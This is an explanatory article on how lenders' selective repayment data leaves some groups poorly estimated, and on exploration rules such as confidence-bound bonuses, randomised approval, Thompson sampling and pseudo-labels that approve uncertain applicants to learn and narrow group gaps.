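# Approving more loans where predictions are uncertain: exploration as a route to fairer lending

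## Why do lenders know less about some applicants than others?

Credit scoring means predicting whether an applicant will repay a loan. The lender fits a statistical model to its past loans, then uses it to estimate the probability of repayment from the applicant's income, debts and payment history. The lender approves applicants whose estimated probability is above a cut-off. Because it only observes repayment on loans it makes, it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

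Lenders know less about applicants from groups that banks have mostly turned away, because those groups have few repayment records. A model's estimates for their members are therefore less reliable, which can lead to more refusals. One proposed remedy is for lenders to approve some of the applicants they are unsure about, see whether they repay, and use the results to correct the model. Proponents hope this would narrow the gaps between groups without quotas or lower standards for anyone.

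### The break-even threshold

Suppose a loan earns the lender a gain *g* if the borrower repays and costs it a loss *l* if the borrower defaults. If the probability of repayment is *p*, the expected profit on the loan is *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*. A refusal earns nothing, so the loan is worth making when *p* × *g* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *l*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p* × (*g* + *l*) > *l*, or

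*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

The right-hand side is the break-even threshold, the repayment probability at which expected gain equals expected loss. If a loan earns the lender $100 in interest when it is repaid and loses $400, after recoveries, when it isn't, the threshold is 400/500, or 80%. On average, the lender gains $25 from an applicant with an 85% chance of repaying and loses $25 on one with a 75% chance.

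The break-even threshold depends on the terms of the loan, not on the applicant, and papers define it in different ways. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) sets the gain at 1 − *c* and the loss at *c*, so the threshold is *c*. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) uses payoffs of +1 for a repaid loan, −1 for a default and 0 for a refusal, so the threshold is one half. Those payoffs simplify the mathematics, but in most consumer lending a default usually costs far more than a good loan earns.

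A lender can work out *g* and *l* from its own books. It has to estimate *p*, and that is where the trouble starts.

### Selective labels

Machine learning models learn from past cases that each have a label, the known outcome, which in lending is "repaid" or "defaulted". These labels are selective, meaning that the lender sees an outcome only if it approves the loan. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, describe four possibilities. A granted loan ends in a gain or a loss, and the lender observes either one. A refused applicant would have either repaid, so that the lender missed a profit, or defaulted, so that it avoided a loss, but the lender never learns which.

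Lee and colleagues argue that a lender should count all four outcomes. Their printed formula credits a refusal with *g* when the applicant would have defaulted and charges it *l* when the applicant would have repaid. The two values appear to be swapped, since this formula would put the break-even threshold at one half for every loan, whatever its terms. If avoiding a default saves *l* and refusing someone who would have repaid costs *g*, the threshold stays at *l* / (*g* + *l*).

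The credit industry has known for decades that it lacks repayment data on the applicants it refuses, a problem it calls sampling bias. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) point out that lenders both build and test their models on accepted applicants, whom an earlier model rated least risky. The tests therefore make the models look better than they will be on all applicants. Lenders usually try to correct for this with reject inference, which means guessing how refused applicants would have behaved and adding the guesses to the data. Kozodoi and colleagues could test this method properly because they had a sample of loans that a lender had approved at random, and they found that it had only modest potential to improve the models.

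Part of the difficulty is that refusals may depend on information missing from the model's data. If a lender decides purely by a score, accepted and refused people with the same recorded features are comparable, and a good model can at least try to extrapolate from one group to the other. But if a loan officer also turns down people for court judgments that the data doesn't record, the accepted applicants are better risks than the average applicant with the same recorded features, and the lender can't work out how much better from the accepted loans alone.

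A lender with few records on a group can refuse it even though its members repay often enough to qualify. In a simple example, groups A and B both repay 85% of the time, the threshold is 80%, and the lender knows only each group's record. Group A has 1,000 past loans, of which 850 were repaid. Group B has 20, of which 15 were repaid, so its recorded rate is 75% and the lender refuses it. This takes no prejudice, and not even very bad luck. A group that truly repays 85% of the time will show 15 or fewer repayments out of 20 about one time in six.

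Ten years later the lender has made another 10,000 loans to group A and knows its repayment rate almost exactly. For group B it still has data on only 20 loans, 15 of which were repaid. Its estimate for group B is as wrong as it was on the first day, and because of that estimate it has rejected every creditworthy applicant from the group.

A lender can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose group B really repays 75% of the time, but 17 of the first 20 borrowers happened to repay. The lender estimates a repayment rate of 85% and approves the group's applicants. About 75 of the next 100 borrowers repay, which brings the record to 92 out of 120, or 77%, and the lender stops approving them. The lender discovers this mistake because approved loans produce repayment data, which refused applications don't. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* therefore describes false rejections as self-fulfilling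 and false acceptances as self-correcting. Over time, a lender that always follows its estimates will correct the ones that are too optimistic and keep the ones that are too pessimistic.

Real models pool data from everybody and predict from features, rather than keeping a separate tally for each group. The refused "group" is therefore more often a type of application, such as one with a short credit history or cash income, that is common in some communities. The model still produces a prediction for these applicants, but it extrapolates from people who don't much resemble them, and the lender has no way to tell whether the prediction is right.

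Kilbertus and colleagues show the effect with realistic score distributions. Their imaginary bank can see applicants' FICO scores, the standard American credit score, but does not know the repayment rate at each score. It needs 70% of its loans to be repaid. It starts with a cautious cut-off, gathers repayment data, fits a model and then lends to anyone the model gives more than a 70% chance of repaying. The researchers drew 10,000 scores for each starting cut-off. When the bank started at 650 or higher, it ended up with an essentially useless rule, and more data of the same kind would not have helped. With a lower starting cut-off, it could end up close to the best possible rule. The same paper proves that a lender who sticks to hard cut-offs can keep using a poor rule indefinitely. A bank that began by rejecting a whole group out of racism would leave the same gap in the data for later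 managers who were not racist.

A lender may also keep turning away a group even when it knows the group's average profitability. Bouyamourn and Tolbert (2025), in *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending*, model a mainstream bank and a subprime bank, which charges more. Loans to the majority and the minority are equally profitable on average, and the mainstream bank knows this. However, it must keep the chance of losing more than a set amount to, say, 5%. If profits are normally distributed, the bank can lend to a group only if it believes the standard deviation of the group's repayments is below a certain ceiling. With an average profit of 25 and a largest tolerable loss of 100, that ceiling is (100 + 25)/1.645, or about 76. A bank that believes the minority's standard deviation is 90, when it is really 60, will not lend to them. The subprime bank still lends to them because its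 higher rates help offset the risk. Only the bank that makes a loan sees how it turns out, so the mainstream bank never corrects its estimate and minority borrowers keep paying the higher rate.

This is a model, not a finding about actual banks. It assumes that lenders keep repayment outcomes to themselves, which is too strong an assumption for the United States, where credit bureaus pool a great deal of repayment history. The assumption is more realistic for payday and car-title lenders, which generally do not report to the bureaus. Someone who relies on them can repay faithfully for years without building a credit history that a bank can see.

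### Measuring the gap between groups

Researchers commonly use three numbers to check whether a lending rule treats groups differently. The table gives an invented example in which each group has 100 applicants, 80 of whom would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 72 | 40 |
| Approved, would default | 8 | 4 |
| Refused, would repay | 8 | 40 |
| Refused, would default | 12 | 16 |
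| **Selection rate** | 80% | 44% |
| **False-positive rate** | 40% | 20% |
| **False-negative rate** | 10% | 50% |

The selection rate is the share of all applicants whom the lender approves, and it differs by 36 percentage points between the two groups. The false-positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan. It is 8 of 20 in group A and 4 of 20 in group B, a difference of 20 points. The false-negative rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender refuses. It is 8 of 80 in group A and 40 of 80 in group B, a difference of 40 points. The false-negative rate matters most to creditworthy applicants because it is their chance of being refused a loan they would repay.

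The lender also cannot compute this number, because it has no outcomes for the two rows of refused applicants. It can compute the repayment rate among the people it approved, which is 72 out of 80 (90%) in group A and 40 out of 44 (91%) in group B. On those records alone, the lender appears to treat the two groups almost identically. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, warn that fairness measures taken only on cases with known outcomes can be highly misleading, so they define their own measures over all applicants. To estimate the true error rates, a researcher needs a simulation, a batch of loans approved at random, or some assumption about the people who were refused.

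Lenders can calculate the selection rate without knowing who repaid, so it is easy to report but also easy to over-interpret. In the FICO example, the harshest starting cut-offs produced rules that approved Black and white applicants at the same rate but were useless to the bank.

### Two kinds of not knowing

With 850 good loans out of 1,000 in group A, the lender knows the group's repayment rate to within a couple of points. It still can't tell which 15 of the next 100 borrowers will default, because that depends on events such as losing a job or having a car break down. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, meaning chance variation in outcomes that remains however much data the lender has. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and it shrinks as the lender learns more. The uncertainty about group B, with its 15 good loans out of 20, is mostly epistemic.

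A confidence interval measures this uncertainty. A standard 95% interval for group A's repayment rate runs from about 83% to 87%, entirely above the 80% threshold. For group B it runs from about 53% to 89%, so lending to that group might be a good business or a terrible one. A rule that uses only the 75% estimate for group B discards that information.

Prediction uncertainty applies the same idea to one applicant. It is how far the true repayment probability could be from the model's estimate. Two applicants can both score 78%, but the score is much less reliable for someone whose only credit history is a phone contract than for someone with twenty years of credit cards and a mortgage. Lee and colleagues classify prediction uncertainty as aleatoric at any one moment and epistemic over time, since data on similar applicants will reduce it. It seems clearer to keep the two separate. Data can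 establish that an applicant's chance of repaying is 85%, but whether that applicant then defaults still depends on luck.

Group-level uncertainty is the average of prediction uncertainty across a group's applicants. Suppose estimates are accurate to within 3 points for well-documented applicants and 18 points for thinly documented ones. If 10 of group A's 100 applicants are thinly documented, the group's average is 4.5 points. If 60 of group B's 100 are, its average is 12. But the other 40 people in group B are as well documented as anyone in group A, and a rule that treated them as unknowns because of their group would misclassify them.

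A lender's predictions may be more uncertain, on average, for one group than another for several reasons. The lender may have refused more of the group's applicants in the past, leaving fewer loans to learn from. A minority group is also smaller, so even a lender that has never discriminated will have fewer records of its members. Some research also finds that minority applicants' credit scores are noisier, which is a separate problem from having too few records.

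### How many people have no score

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) divides adults into those with a credit record that a standard model can score, those with a record that it can't score, and those with no record, whom the CFPB calls "credit invisible". Records can't be scored when they contain too little history or no recent activity.

Brevoort, Grimm and Kambara (2015), in *Data Point*, produced the much-quoted estimate that 26 million adults, or 11%, were "credit invisible" in December 2010, meaning they had no credit record. The CFPB withdrew that estimate in 2025. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, explain that the original data left out people whose records held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the first report wrongly counted them as credit invisible. A smaller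 error lowered the estimate, because the report counted a credit inquiry alone as a record. Correcting both errors reduces the 2010 figure to 13.5 million, or 5.8% of adults.

Although the revision roughly halved the estimated share of adults with no credit record in 2010, the share without a usable score fell only from 19.3% to 18.4%. Most of the people removed from the "no record" group were reclassified as "unscored", which raised that group from 8.3% to 12.7% of adults. The two kinds of applicant look much alike to a lender using a standard score.

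The real improvement came afterwards. Kambara and Luce estimate that in December 2020, the latest date available, 2.7% of adults (7.0 million) had no record and another 9.8% had a record but no score, so about one adult in eight had no score.

The CFPB has not yet broken down its correction by group, so its only figures by race are the old ones. Using 2010 data, Brevoort and colleagues estimated that about 15% of Black and Hispanic adults were credit invisible, against 9% of white and Asian adults. A further 13% of Black, 12% of Hispanic and 7% of white adults had unscored records. The invisibility rates are too high, for the reasons just given. Credit records also do not list race, so the researchers estimated the racial split by assigning each neighbourhood's invisible adults to groups in proportion to who lived there. They think this probably understates the gap. Income and age mattered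 even more. Almost 30% of adults in low-income neighbourhoods had no record, against 4% in upper-income ones, and more than 80% of 18- and 19-year-olds had no score.

Newer evidence on group differences comes from a household survey by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits. *2023 FDIC National Survey of Unbanked and Underbanked Households* (Christensen, Presler and Weinstein, 2024) reports that 15.7% of households had used no mainstream credit in the previous twelve months (no credit card, mortgage, car loan, student loan or other personal loan), and so probably had no credit score. The share was 11.2% for white households, 25.5% for Hispanic households, 28.6% for Black households and 32.9% for American Indian or Alaska Native households, though the last figure comes from a much smaller sample. Income does not fully explain these differences.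 Among households earning between $50,000 and $75,000, 17.7% of Black households and 8.3% of white households had used no mainstream credit.

The figures show that applicants lenders know very little about are more likely than average to be young, poor, Black, Hispanic or Native American. They don't prove that mistaken refusals caused the gaps. Some people without credit never wanted any, and a nineteen-year-old has had little time to build a history.

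### Exploration and exploitation

A lender considering applicants from group B can exploit, approving only those its current model predicts to be profitable, or explore, approving an applicant partly to learn whether such applicants repay. According to *Profitable Bandits* (2018), lenders cannot avoid choosing between treating clients according to current risk estimates and using some of them to improve those estimates.

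The title refers to the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and can't use the same pull both to test a new machine and to play the best one found so far. Lending is an unusual version of this problem because the lender has only two options, approve or refuse, and learns nothing by refusing.

Suppose 100 people from group B apply each year. If the lender's estimate of a 75% repayment rate is right, lending to all of them for a year would lose $2,500, and the lender would learn only that its estimate was correct. If the true rate is 85%, the lender would earn $2,500, its record for the group would rise to about 100 repayments out of 120 loans, or 83%, and it would keep lending to group B. If the lender thinks there is a one in four chance that the true rate is 85%, and otherwise it is 75%, the first year has an expected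 cost of $1,250 and each later year has an expected gain of $625. Exploration therefore pays for itself after two more years. This calculation favors exploration because it assumes that one year of loans settles the question and that the lender can wait. A lender with 10 such applicants a year, or one that may be out of business in eighteen months, would reasonably calculate differently.

Exploration can only be worthwhile where the lender's uncertainty interval includes the approval threshold. Group A's whole interval is above the threshold, so another loan there would earn money but would not change any decision. Lending to applicants whose whole interval is far below the threshold would not change any decision either.

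## How does uncertainty turn into an approved loan?

When an applicant's confidence interval includes the break-even threshold, the lender can refuse the loan, pass the application to a loan officer, or explore by approving the loan to learn whether the applicant repays. Refusing is simplest, but it most affects the groups with the least data and provides no new repayment data about them.

Human review can burden applicants from under-represented groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines two versions of it. In one, called "selective abstention", the software withholds any prediction that is too uncertain, and a loan officer decides without it. These applicants tend to get more uncertain predictions, so they go to manual review more often, wait longer for an answer and depend more on which officer they get. Two equally creditworthy people can go through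 different processes because the lender has less data on one of their groups.

"Selective friction" avoids the separate queue by showing the officer every prediction and marking the uncertain ones with a yellow flag. However, an officer may treat the flag as a reason to refuse someone who the model predicts will repay, which Sargeant and colleagues consider the most troubling case. An officer could also use local knowledge to approve someone the model wrongly scores low, but Sargeant and colleagues think the evidence for this is weak. They cite Angelova and colleagues, who found that most overrides of a model either were no better than random or favoured groups that were already better off. Sargeant and colleagues describe this as a study of lenders, but it looked at judges deciding bail, so it is only indirect evidence about loan officers. A review adds to the lender's repayment data only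 if it ends in a loan.

The measure of uncertainty matters too. Sargeant and colleagues use entropy, which depends only on the predicted probability *p*:

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is highest, at 1, when *p* is 50%, and falls to 0 when *p* is 0% or 100%. An estimate of 78% has an entropy of 0.76 whether it is based on 100 past loans or 2,500. High entropy therefore identifies applicants whose outcomes are hard to predict, including many whose outcomes would remain so however much the lender learned. A lender that wants to explore needs a measure of uncertainty that shrinks as loans accumulate.

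### Why some exploration is necessary

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lender can choose the most profitable rule according to its own records and still end up with a poor one. Suppose a bank breaks even when 70% of its borrowers repay, and it lends only to people with credit scores above 650. People scoring between 620 and 650 would repay 75% of the time, but the bank doesn't know this. The proof then works like this:

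1. The bank's repayment records contain nobody who scored between 620 and 650.
2. The bank compares possible new rules by the profit each would have made on those records. A rule's treatment of people scoring between 620 and 650 can't affect the result, because the records contain no such people.
3. A rule that refuses them therefore ties with an otherwise identical rule that accepts them, and the bank may pick either.
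4. Among real applicants, the rule that refuses them earns less, because it gives up profitable loans.

A bank can still avoid getting stuck if its model happens to extrapolate correctly to people it has no data on, because the bank will then pick the better rule.

Updating the model repeatedly doesn't necessarily help. Some learning methods, such as gradient-boosted trees, change their predictions only when they make mistakes on the training data. If the bank's first rule was too strict and its model makes no mistakes on the loans the bank approved, an update never turns a refusal into an approval. Kilbertus and colleagues calculate that if each update has at most a 1% chance of reversing any refusals, there is at least an 80% chance that the bank has not found the best rule after 20 updates.

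The solution is to give every type of applicant some chance of approval. Kilbertus and colleagues show that this chance can be much lower than 50%, as long as it is never zero, so a bank doesn't have to decide every application by coin toss and accept the heavy losses that would follow. The approvals don't have to be random either, since approving every twentieth applicant would also work.

The lender then has to correct for having approved some types of applicant more often than others, which it does by dividing each loan's result by its chance of approval. Suppose the lender approves 5% of the people scoring between 620 and 650. Out of 1,000 such applicants, it lends to 50, and 38 repay. Each loan counts 20 times, so the lender estimates that 760 of the 1,000 would have repaid. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lender collecting data this way can get as close as it likes to the best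 rule if it collects enough. The estimates are noisy, though. One more default among those 50 borrowers would lower the estimate by 20 people.

### Approving the clear cases and randomising the rest

It would be wasteful to refuse, at random, people whom the model expects to be profitable. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore propose a "semi-logistic" policy. The lender computes a score *s* from the applicant's features, scaled so that 0 is the cut-off, and approves the applicant with probability

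- 1, if *s* ≥ 0
- 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)), if *s* < 0.

An applicant with a score of −1 has a 27% chance of approval, compared with 12% at −2 and just under 2% at −4. The lender collects a batch of results, adjusts the weights in the score to raise its expected profit, and repeats.

Kilbertus and colleagues compared this policy with a fully random version, in which even good applicants face some chance of refusal, and with a lender that repeatedly refits a model and applies a hard cut-off. They ran each method 30 times, with 200 rounds per run. The policies' input was a single feature in the artificial data and never included the applicant's group.

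In the first artificial population, the chance of repayment rose steadily with the feature, so the best possible rule was a single cut-off, which the exploring policies found. The hard cut-off policy stayed too strict because its model fitted the applicants it had data on and never received data on the rest. It also produced a larger difference in selection rates between the groups than the best rule would have. The exploring policies produced a difference similar to the best rule's or smaller.

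The second population had two separate ranges of profitable applicants with an unprofitable range between them. The hard cut-off policy found only the upper range, while the exploring policies found the best single cut-off, which admitted both. In this population, though, higher profit could come with a larger difference in selection rates between groups. Exploration moves a lender towards the most profitable rule, and whether that rule treats groups more equally depends on the applicants.

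The researchers also used real records of criminal defendants in Florida, collected by the news organisation ProPublica, with release standing in for the loan and rearrest for the outcome. The hard cut-off did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies then overtook it, and they had consistently smaller differences in release rates between white and other defendants. Even after subtracting the utility lost to exploring, their total utility was ahead after round 100. Each round contained 4,096 decisions, so this took about 400,000 decisions, all with immediate results. A small lender might never make that many, and it would wait months or years to see each outcome. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that the records were probably also incomplete because of earlier court decisions.

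None of these results required the lender to aim for equal approval rates. Kilbertus and colleagues also tested a version that subtracts from profit a penalty proportional to the square of the difference in approval rates between groups. A large enough penalty removed the difference but lowered utility. This version uses group membership to train the policy, but not to decide on individual applicants.

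The semi-logistic policy doesn't measure uncertainty, which is odd for a method of dealing with it. Two applicants with a score of −1 have the same 27% chance of being approved, even if the lender has records of thousands of borrowers similar to one and hardly any similar to the other.

### Adding the uncertainty to the estimate

A more direct approach is to judge each applicant by the optimistic end of the confidence interval. Lee and colleagues write the rule as

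approve if *p̂* + Δ > threshold,

where *p̂* is the estimated repayment probability and Δ is the half-width of the interval. Compared with an ordinary cut-off, this rule can only add approvals. The applicants who benefit are those whose estimate falls short of the threshold by less than their own Δ.

Lee and colleagues calculate Δ for logistic regression, the standard model in credit scoring. Logistic regression multiplies each of the applicant's features by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The coefficients are estimates, so the probability is uncertain too. The "delta method" works out by how much:

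Δ = 1.96 × *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) × √(*x*ᵀ(*X*ᵀ*WX*)⁻¹*x*).

*x* is the list of the applicant's features, *X* is the table of past borrowers' features, and *W* contains *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) for each past borrower. The matrix *X*ᵀ*WX* adds up the information in past loans, so its inverse gets smaller as loans accumulate. The square root is the standard error of the applicant's total, and it is large when few past borrowers resemble the applicant. Multiplying by *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) converts an error in the total into an error in the probability, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval.

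If the lender knows nothing about applicants except which segment they belong to, the formula reduces to the usual one for a proportion, where *n* is the number of past loans in the segment:

Δ = 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n*).

Suppose a lender earns 25 cents on each dollar lent if the borrower repays and loses the whole dollar if the borrower defaults. With *g* = 0.25 and *l* = 1, the break-even threshold is 1/1.25, or 0.80. The lender has made 2,500 loans to salaried applicants and 100 to applicants paid in cash, and both segments have repaid 78% of their loans.

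A lender using an ordinary cut-off refuses both segments. Adding the uncertainty gives salaried applicants an upper bound of 0.78 + 0.016 = 0.796, so the lender still refuses them. The upper bound for cash-paid applicants is 0.78 + 0.081 = 0.861, so the lender approves them. The decisions differ because 100 loans to cash-paid applicants are too few to rule out a profitable repayment rate, while 2,500 loans to salaried applicants are nearly enough.

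The bonus shrinks as the lender makes more loans. If cash-paid borrowers go on repaying 78% of the time, the figures change like this:

| Loans to the cash-paid segment | Half-width Δ | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.081 | 0.861 | Approve |
| 400 | 0.041 | 0.821 | Approve |
| 900 | 0.027 | 0.807 | Approve |
| 1,400 | 0.022 | 0.802 | Approve |
| 2,500 | 0.016 | 0.796 | Refuse |

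Halving the bonus requires four times as many loans. The lender stops at about 1,650 loans, after making roughly 1,550 exploratory loans with an expected loss of 2.5 cents per dollar lent.

The lender reaches a decision sooner at other repayment rates. If the true rate for cash-paid borrowers is 85%, about 34 of the next 40 will repay, bringing the segment's record to 112 out of 140, or exactly 80%. From then on the lender approves them on the estimate alone. If the true rate is only 70%, the upper bound falls below the threshold after about 100 more loans. The rule explores longest when the true rate is just below the threshold.

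The figure of 1.96 is a statistical convention, and nobody chose it to maximise a lender's profit. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out the profit-maximising rule for a single segment. Let *V*(*n*, *p̂*) be the most that the lender can expect to earn from now on with a segment that has *n* past loans and a repayment rate of *p̂*. If *c* is the break-even threshold, then

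*V*(*n*, *p̂*) = the larger of 0 and *p̂* − *c* + γ[*p̂* × *V*(after a repayment) + (1 − *p̂*) × *V*(after a default)].

The term *p̂* − *c* is the expected profit on the next loan. The bracketed term is the expected value of all later loans, given what the lender learns from the next one. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, measures how much the lender cares about later applicants. The lender should approve the next loan as long as the total is positive, even if that loan is expected to lose money.

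Wei proves that the best cut-off starts lenient and rises towards *c* as results come in, following the same pattern as the upper-bound rule. How lenient it is depends on the lender's patience. Wei plots results for a threshold of 0.8 with γ at 0.99 and 0.95. At 0.99, profit on an applicant a hundred places down the queue counts 37% as much as profit today. In both cases, a segment with 100 past loans is worth almost as much as it would be if the lender knew its repayment rate exactly. This suggests that a lender this impatient would gain little from exploring the cash-paid segment, and that using the 95% bound would keep it exploring for longer than is profitable.

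After an early run of defaults, the most profitable rule can also permanently abandon a good segment. But Wei shows that a lender that cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future should always keep some chance of approval, whatever the record.

### The general exploration bonus

Statisticians call rules that use the optimistic end of an interval upper confidence bound, or UCB, rules. The general form adds an exploration bonus to the estimate:

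score = *p̂* + α√(*x*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*x*).

*V* is a matrix that summarizes the features of everyone whose outcome the lender has seen, and α sets the weight given to exploration. The bonus is larger for applicants who resemble fewer past borrowers. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, used this formula to choose which job applicants to interview, with α set to 1.96 and each feature measured relative to its average.

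This bonus leaves out the *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) terms of the delta method, and the omission can make a large difference. If the only features are the two segments, the square root is 1/√*n*. With α at 1.96, the bonus is 0.039 for salaried applicants and 0.196 for cash-paid applicants. The scores are 0.819 and 0.976, so the lender would now explore both segments, and it would stop exploring a segment only after more than 9,600 loans there at a 78% repayment rate. Setting α to about 0.81 would reproduce the earlier bounds. A lender using this formula therefore has to choose α carefully, because 1.96 doesn't give the usual 95% interval here.

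The simpler UCB bonus has an advantage when data is very scarce. If a segment's first five borrowers all default, *p̂* is 0 and the formula for a proportion gives a half-width of 0, as though the lender were certain that nobody in the segment will repay. The UCB bonus is still 0.88, so the lender keeps exploring.

### Drawing applicants at random

Under the rules above, the lender approves everybody whose upper bound is high enough. If thousands of cash-paid applicants arrive in one month, it has to lend to all of them before it sees a single result. Lee and colleagues limit the risk with an exploration budget. An applicant is eligible if the interval spans the threshold:

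*p̂* − Δ ≤ threshold ≤ *p̂* + Δ.

The lender draws eligible applicants at random and lends to them until the budget runs out. Everyone else faces the ordinary cut-off. If 400 applicants are eligible and the budget covers 40 loans, each has a 10% chance of being drawn. Lee and colleagues tested this rule in a simulated bank, along with two variants, one that draws from a wider band of middling applicants and one that favours applicants with higher estimates.

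The lender draws from everyone in the band alike, including applicants whose estimates are already above the threshold. When it draws one of them, it spends part of its budget on a loan it would have made anyway. It would learn more from the same budget if it drew only from applicants whose estimates are below the threshold.

Thompson sampling uses chance in a different way. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) cites the 1933 paper by William R. Thompson from which the method takes its name. The lender keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of its model's coefficients. For each decision, or each batch of decisions, it

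1. draws one set of coefficients at random from that distribution
2. calculates applicants' repayment probabilities as if those coefficients were correct
3. approves the applicants who look good enough
4. updates the distribution with the results.

The draws vary widely where the lender has little data, so poorly documented applicants sometimes look much better than their average estimate. The draws vary less as data accumulates. In the two-segment example, a draw for the cash-paid segment exceeds 0.80 about 31% of the time, while a draw for the salaried segment does so less than 1% of the time. If the lender makes one draw a month, at first it approves cash-paid applicants in roughly one month out of three.

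The exact distribution of the coefficients is hard to calculate for logistic regression, so *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (Kiatsupaibul, Chansiripas and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with a normal distribution centred on the best estimate. The spread of this distribution comes from much the same information as the delta method uses. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) gives a simpler version that tracks the precision of each coefficient separately and ignores how their errors are related. Each new result adds *x*² × *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) to a coefficient's precision, where *x* is the value of the corresponding feature.

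Kiatsupaibul and colleagues simulated a lender that chooses 10 out of 100 new applicants in each round. About 27% of applicants would default. A repaid loan earns 0.2 and a default costs 0.8, so lending again breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. They compared Thompson sampling with a "greedy" lender that always picks the applicants it currently predicts are best. When borrowers came from four groups with different repayment patterns, Thompson sampling ended with lower regret because the greedy lender settled too early on an inferior group.

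The greedy lender did best when there was only one group, since new applicants were varied enough for it to learn from. It also did best with four groups when a neural network generated the repayments but the lenders still fitted logistic regressions, although no lender made a profit in that case. Exploration collects more data, but the data is of limited use to a model that can't represent the true pattern.

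Thompson sampling also learns slowly about options that look unpromising. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) reports simulations in which an insurer sorts claims into 50 categories and uses Thompson sampling to decide which to investigate. It soon identified the categories with a lot of fraud, but its estimates for those with little fraud were still poor after 1,000 investigations. A lender would have the same problem with segments that have low estimated repayment rates. This is harmless if those segments really are bad risks, but if they only look bad because a few early borrowers happened to default, the lender would be slow to correct the mistake.

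### Adding imaginary repayments

Neural networks have thousands or millions of coefficients, which makes it hard to calculate a trustworthy interval for each applicant. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, avoid the calculation. Their method tests how easily the model would change its mind about an applicant:

1. The lender approves the whole first batch of applicants and trains a network on the results.
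2. When a new batch arrives, the network picks out those it would refuse, and the lender selects a random share of them.
3. The lender adds the selected applicants to a copy of the training data, labelled as if they had already repaid. These invented outcomes are called pseudo-labels.
4. It trains a second network on this data and approves every applicant in the batch whom the second network accepts.
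5. It discards the pseudo-labels and adds the real outcomes of the approved loans to its records.

The second network minimises

(error on real loans) − *W* × Σ log *p*(*x*) + (a penalty for large coefficients),

where the sum runs over the applicants with pseudo-labels and *W* sets how much each pseudo-label counts. Predicting repayment for these applicants reduces the middle term, but it increases the error on real loans if similar borrowers have defaulted. Where there are few similar borrowers, the pseudo-labels win. Where there are many, the real outcomes win.

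Imaginary repayments raise a segment's repayment rate more when it has fewer records. The cash-paid segment, with 78 repayments out of 100, needs 11 to exceed 80%, while the salaried segment, with 1,950 out of 2,500, needs 251. If the pseudo-labels together count for 50 imaginary repayments, the lender explores only the cash-paid segment. If the approved borrowers default, those defaults go into the records and make the next round of pseudo-labels less likely to lift the segment's rate above 80%.

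Pacchiano and colleagues prove that the method's regret grows only logarithmically, meaning more and more slowly as applicants arrive. The proof assumes that every applicant's true score is at least a fixed distance from the break-even point, which excludes the borderline applicants that real lenders often see. It also requires particular values for *W* and other settings, and it assumes the lender processes applicants one at a time. Their experiments used simpler settings and batches of 32, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the version they tested.

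In the experiments, which used no loan data, the network had to identify people earning more than $50,000, bank customers who would respond to a marketing campaign, and handwritten images of the digit 5. A correct acceptance earned 1 point and a mistaken one lost 1 point, so the threshold was 50%. Over 2,000 rounds, the method matched or beat a greedy network, a network that also accepted some cases at random, and a neural version of UCB. Among cases that the ordinary network would have refused, the method was three to five times more likely to accept a good one than a bad one. Mistaken acceptances do more damage at a lending threshold of 80%, where each default wipes out the profit on four good loans.

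### The rules compared

The table applies each rule to the two segments, which have the same estimated repayment rate of 78% and a threshold of 80%.

| Rule | Random? | Uses group membership? | Salaried (2,500 loans) | Cash-paid (100 loans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cut-off | No | Not needed | Refuse | Refuse |
| Semi-logistic policy | Yes, below the cut-off | Not in the tests | Same chance as cash-paid, if scores are equal | Same chance as salaried, if scores are equal |
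| Estimate plus Δ | No | Not needed | Refuse | Approve |
| UCB bonus, α = 1.96 | No | Optional | Approve | Approve |
| Random draw within a budget | Yes | Not needed | Refuse | Approve some |
| Thompson sampling | Yes | Yes, in the version by Kiatsupaibul and colleagues | Approve in under 1% of draws | Approve in about 31% of draws |
| Pseudo-labels | Partly | Not needed | Approve if they count for more than 250 repayments | Approve if they count for more than 10 |

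"Not needed" means the rule works without knowing an applicant's group. A lender could still include race or sex among the model's features, and the estimate and its interval would then depend on them. Lee and colleagues' imaginary bank observes the protected characteristic. Li and colleagues include race, ethnicity and gender in their main hiring model but not in a second version. Kiatsupaibul and colleagues fit separate coefficients for each group of borrowers, so two people with identical finances can get different scores. Their groups are abstract, so a lender could define them by type of job or loan instead of race.

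A rule that ignores group membership will still approve more people from a poorly documented group if their features are rare in the lender's records, along with other people who have rare features. Li and colleagues note that white and Asian applicants could receive large bonuses if their education and work histories were varied enough. They add that the bonuses fade for everyone as data accumulates, so any lasting increase in approvals has to come from what the lender learns about repayment.

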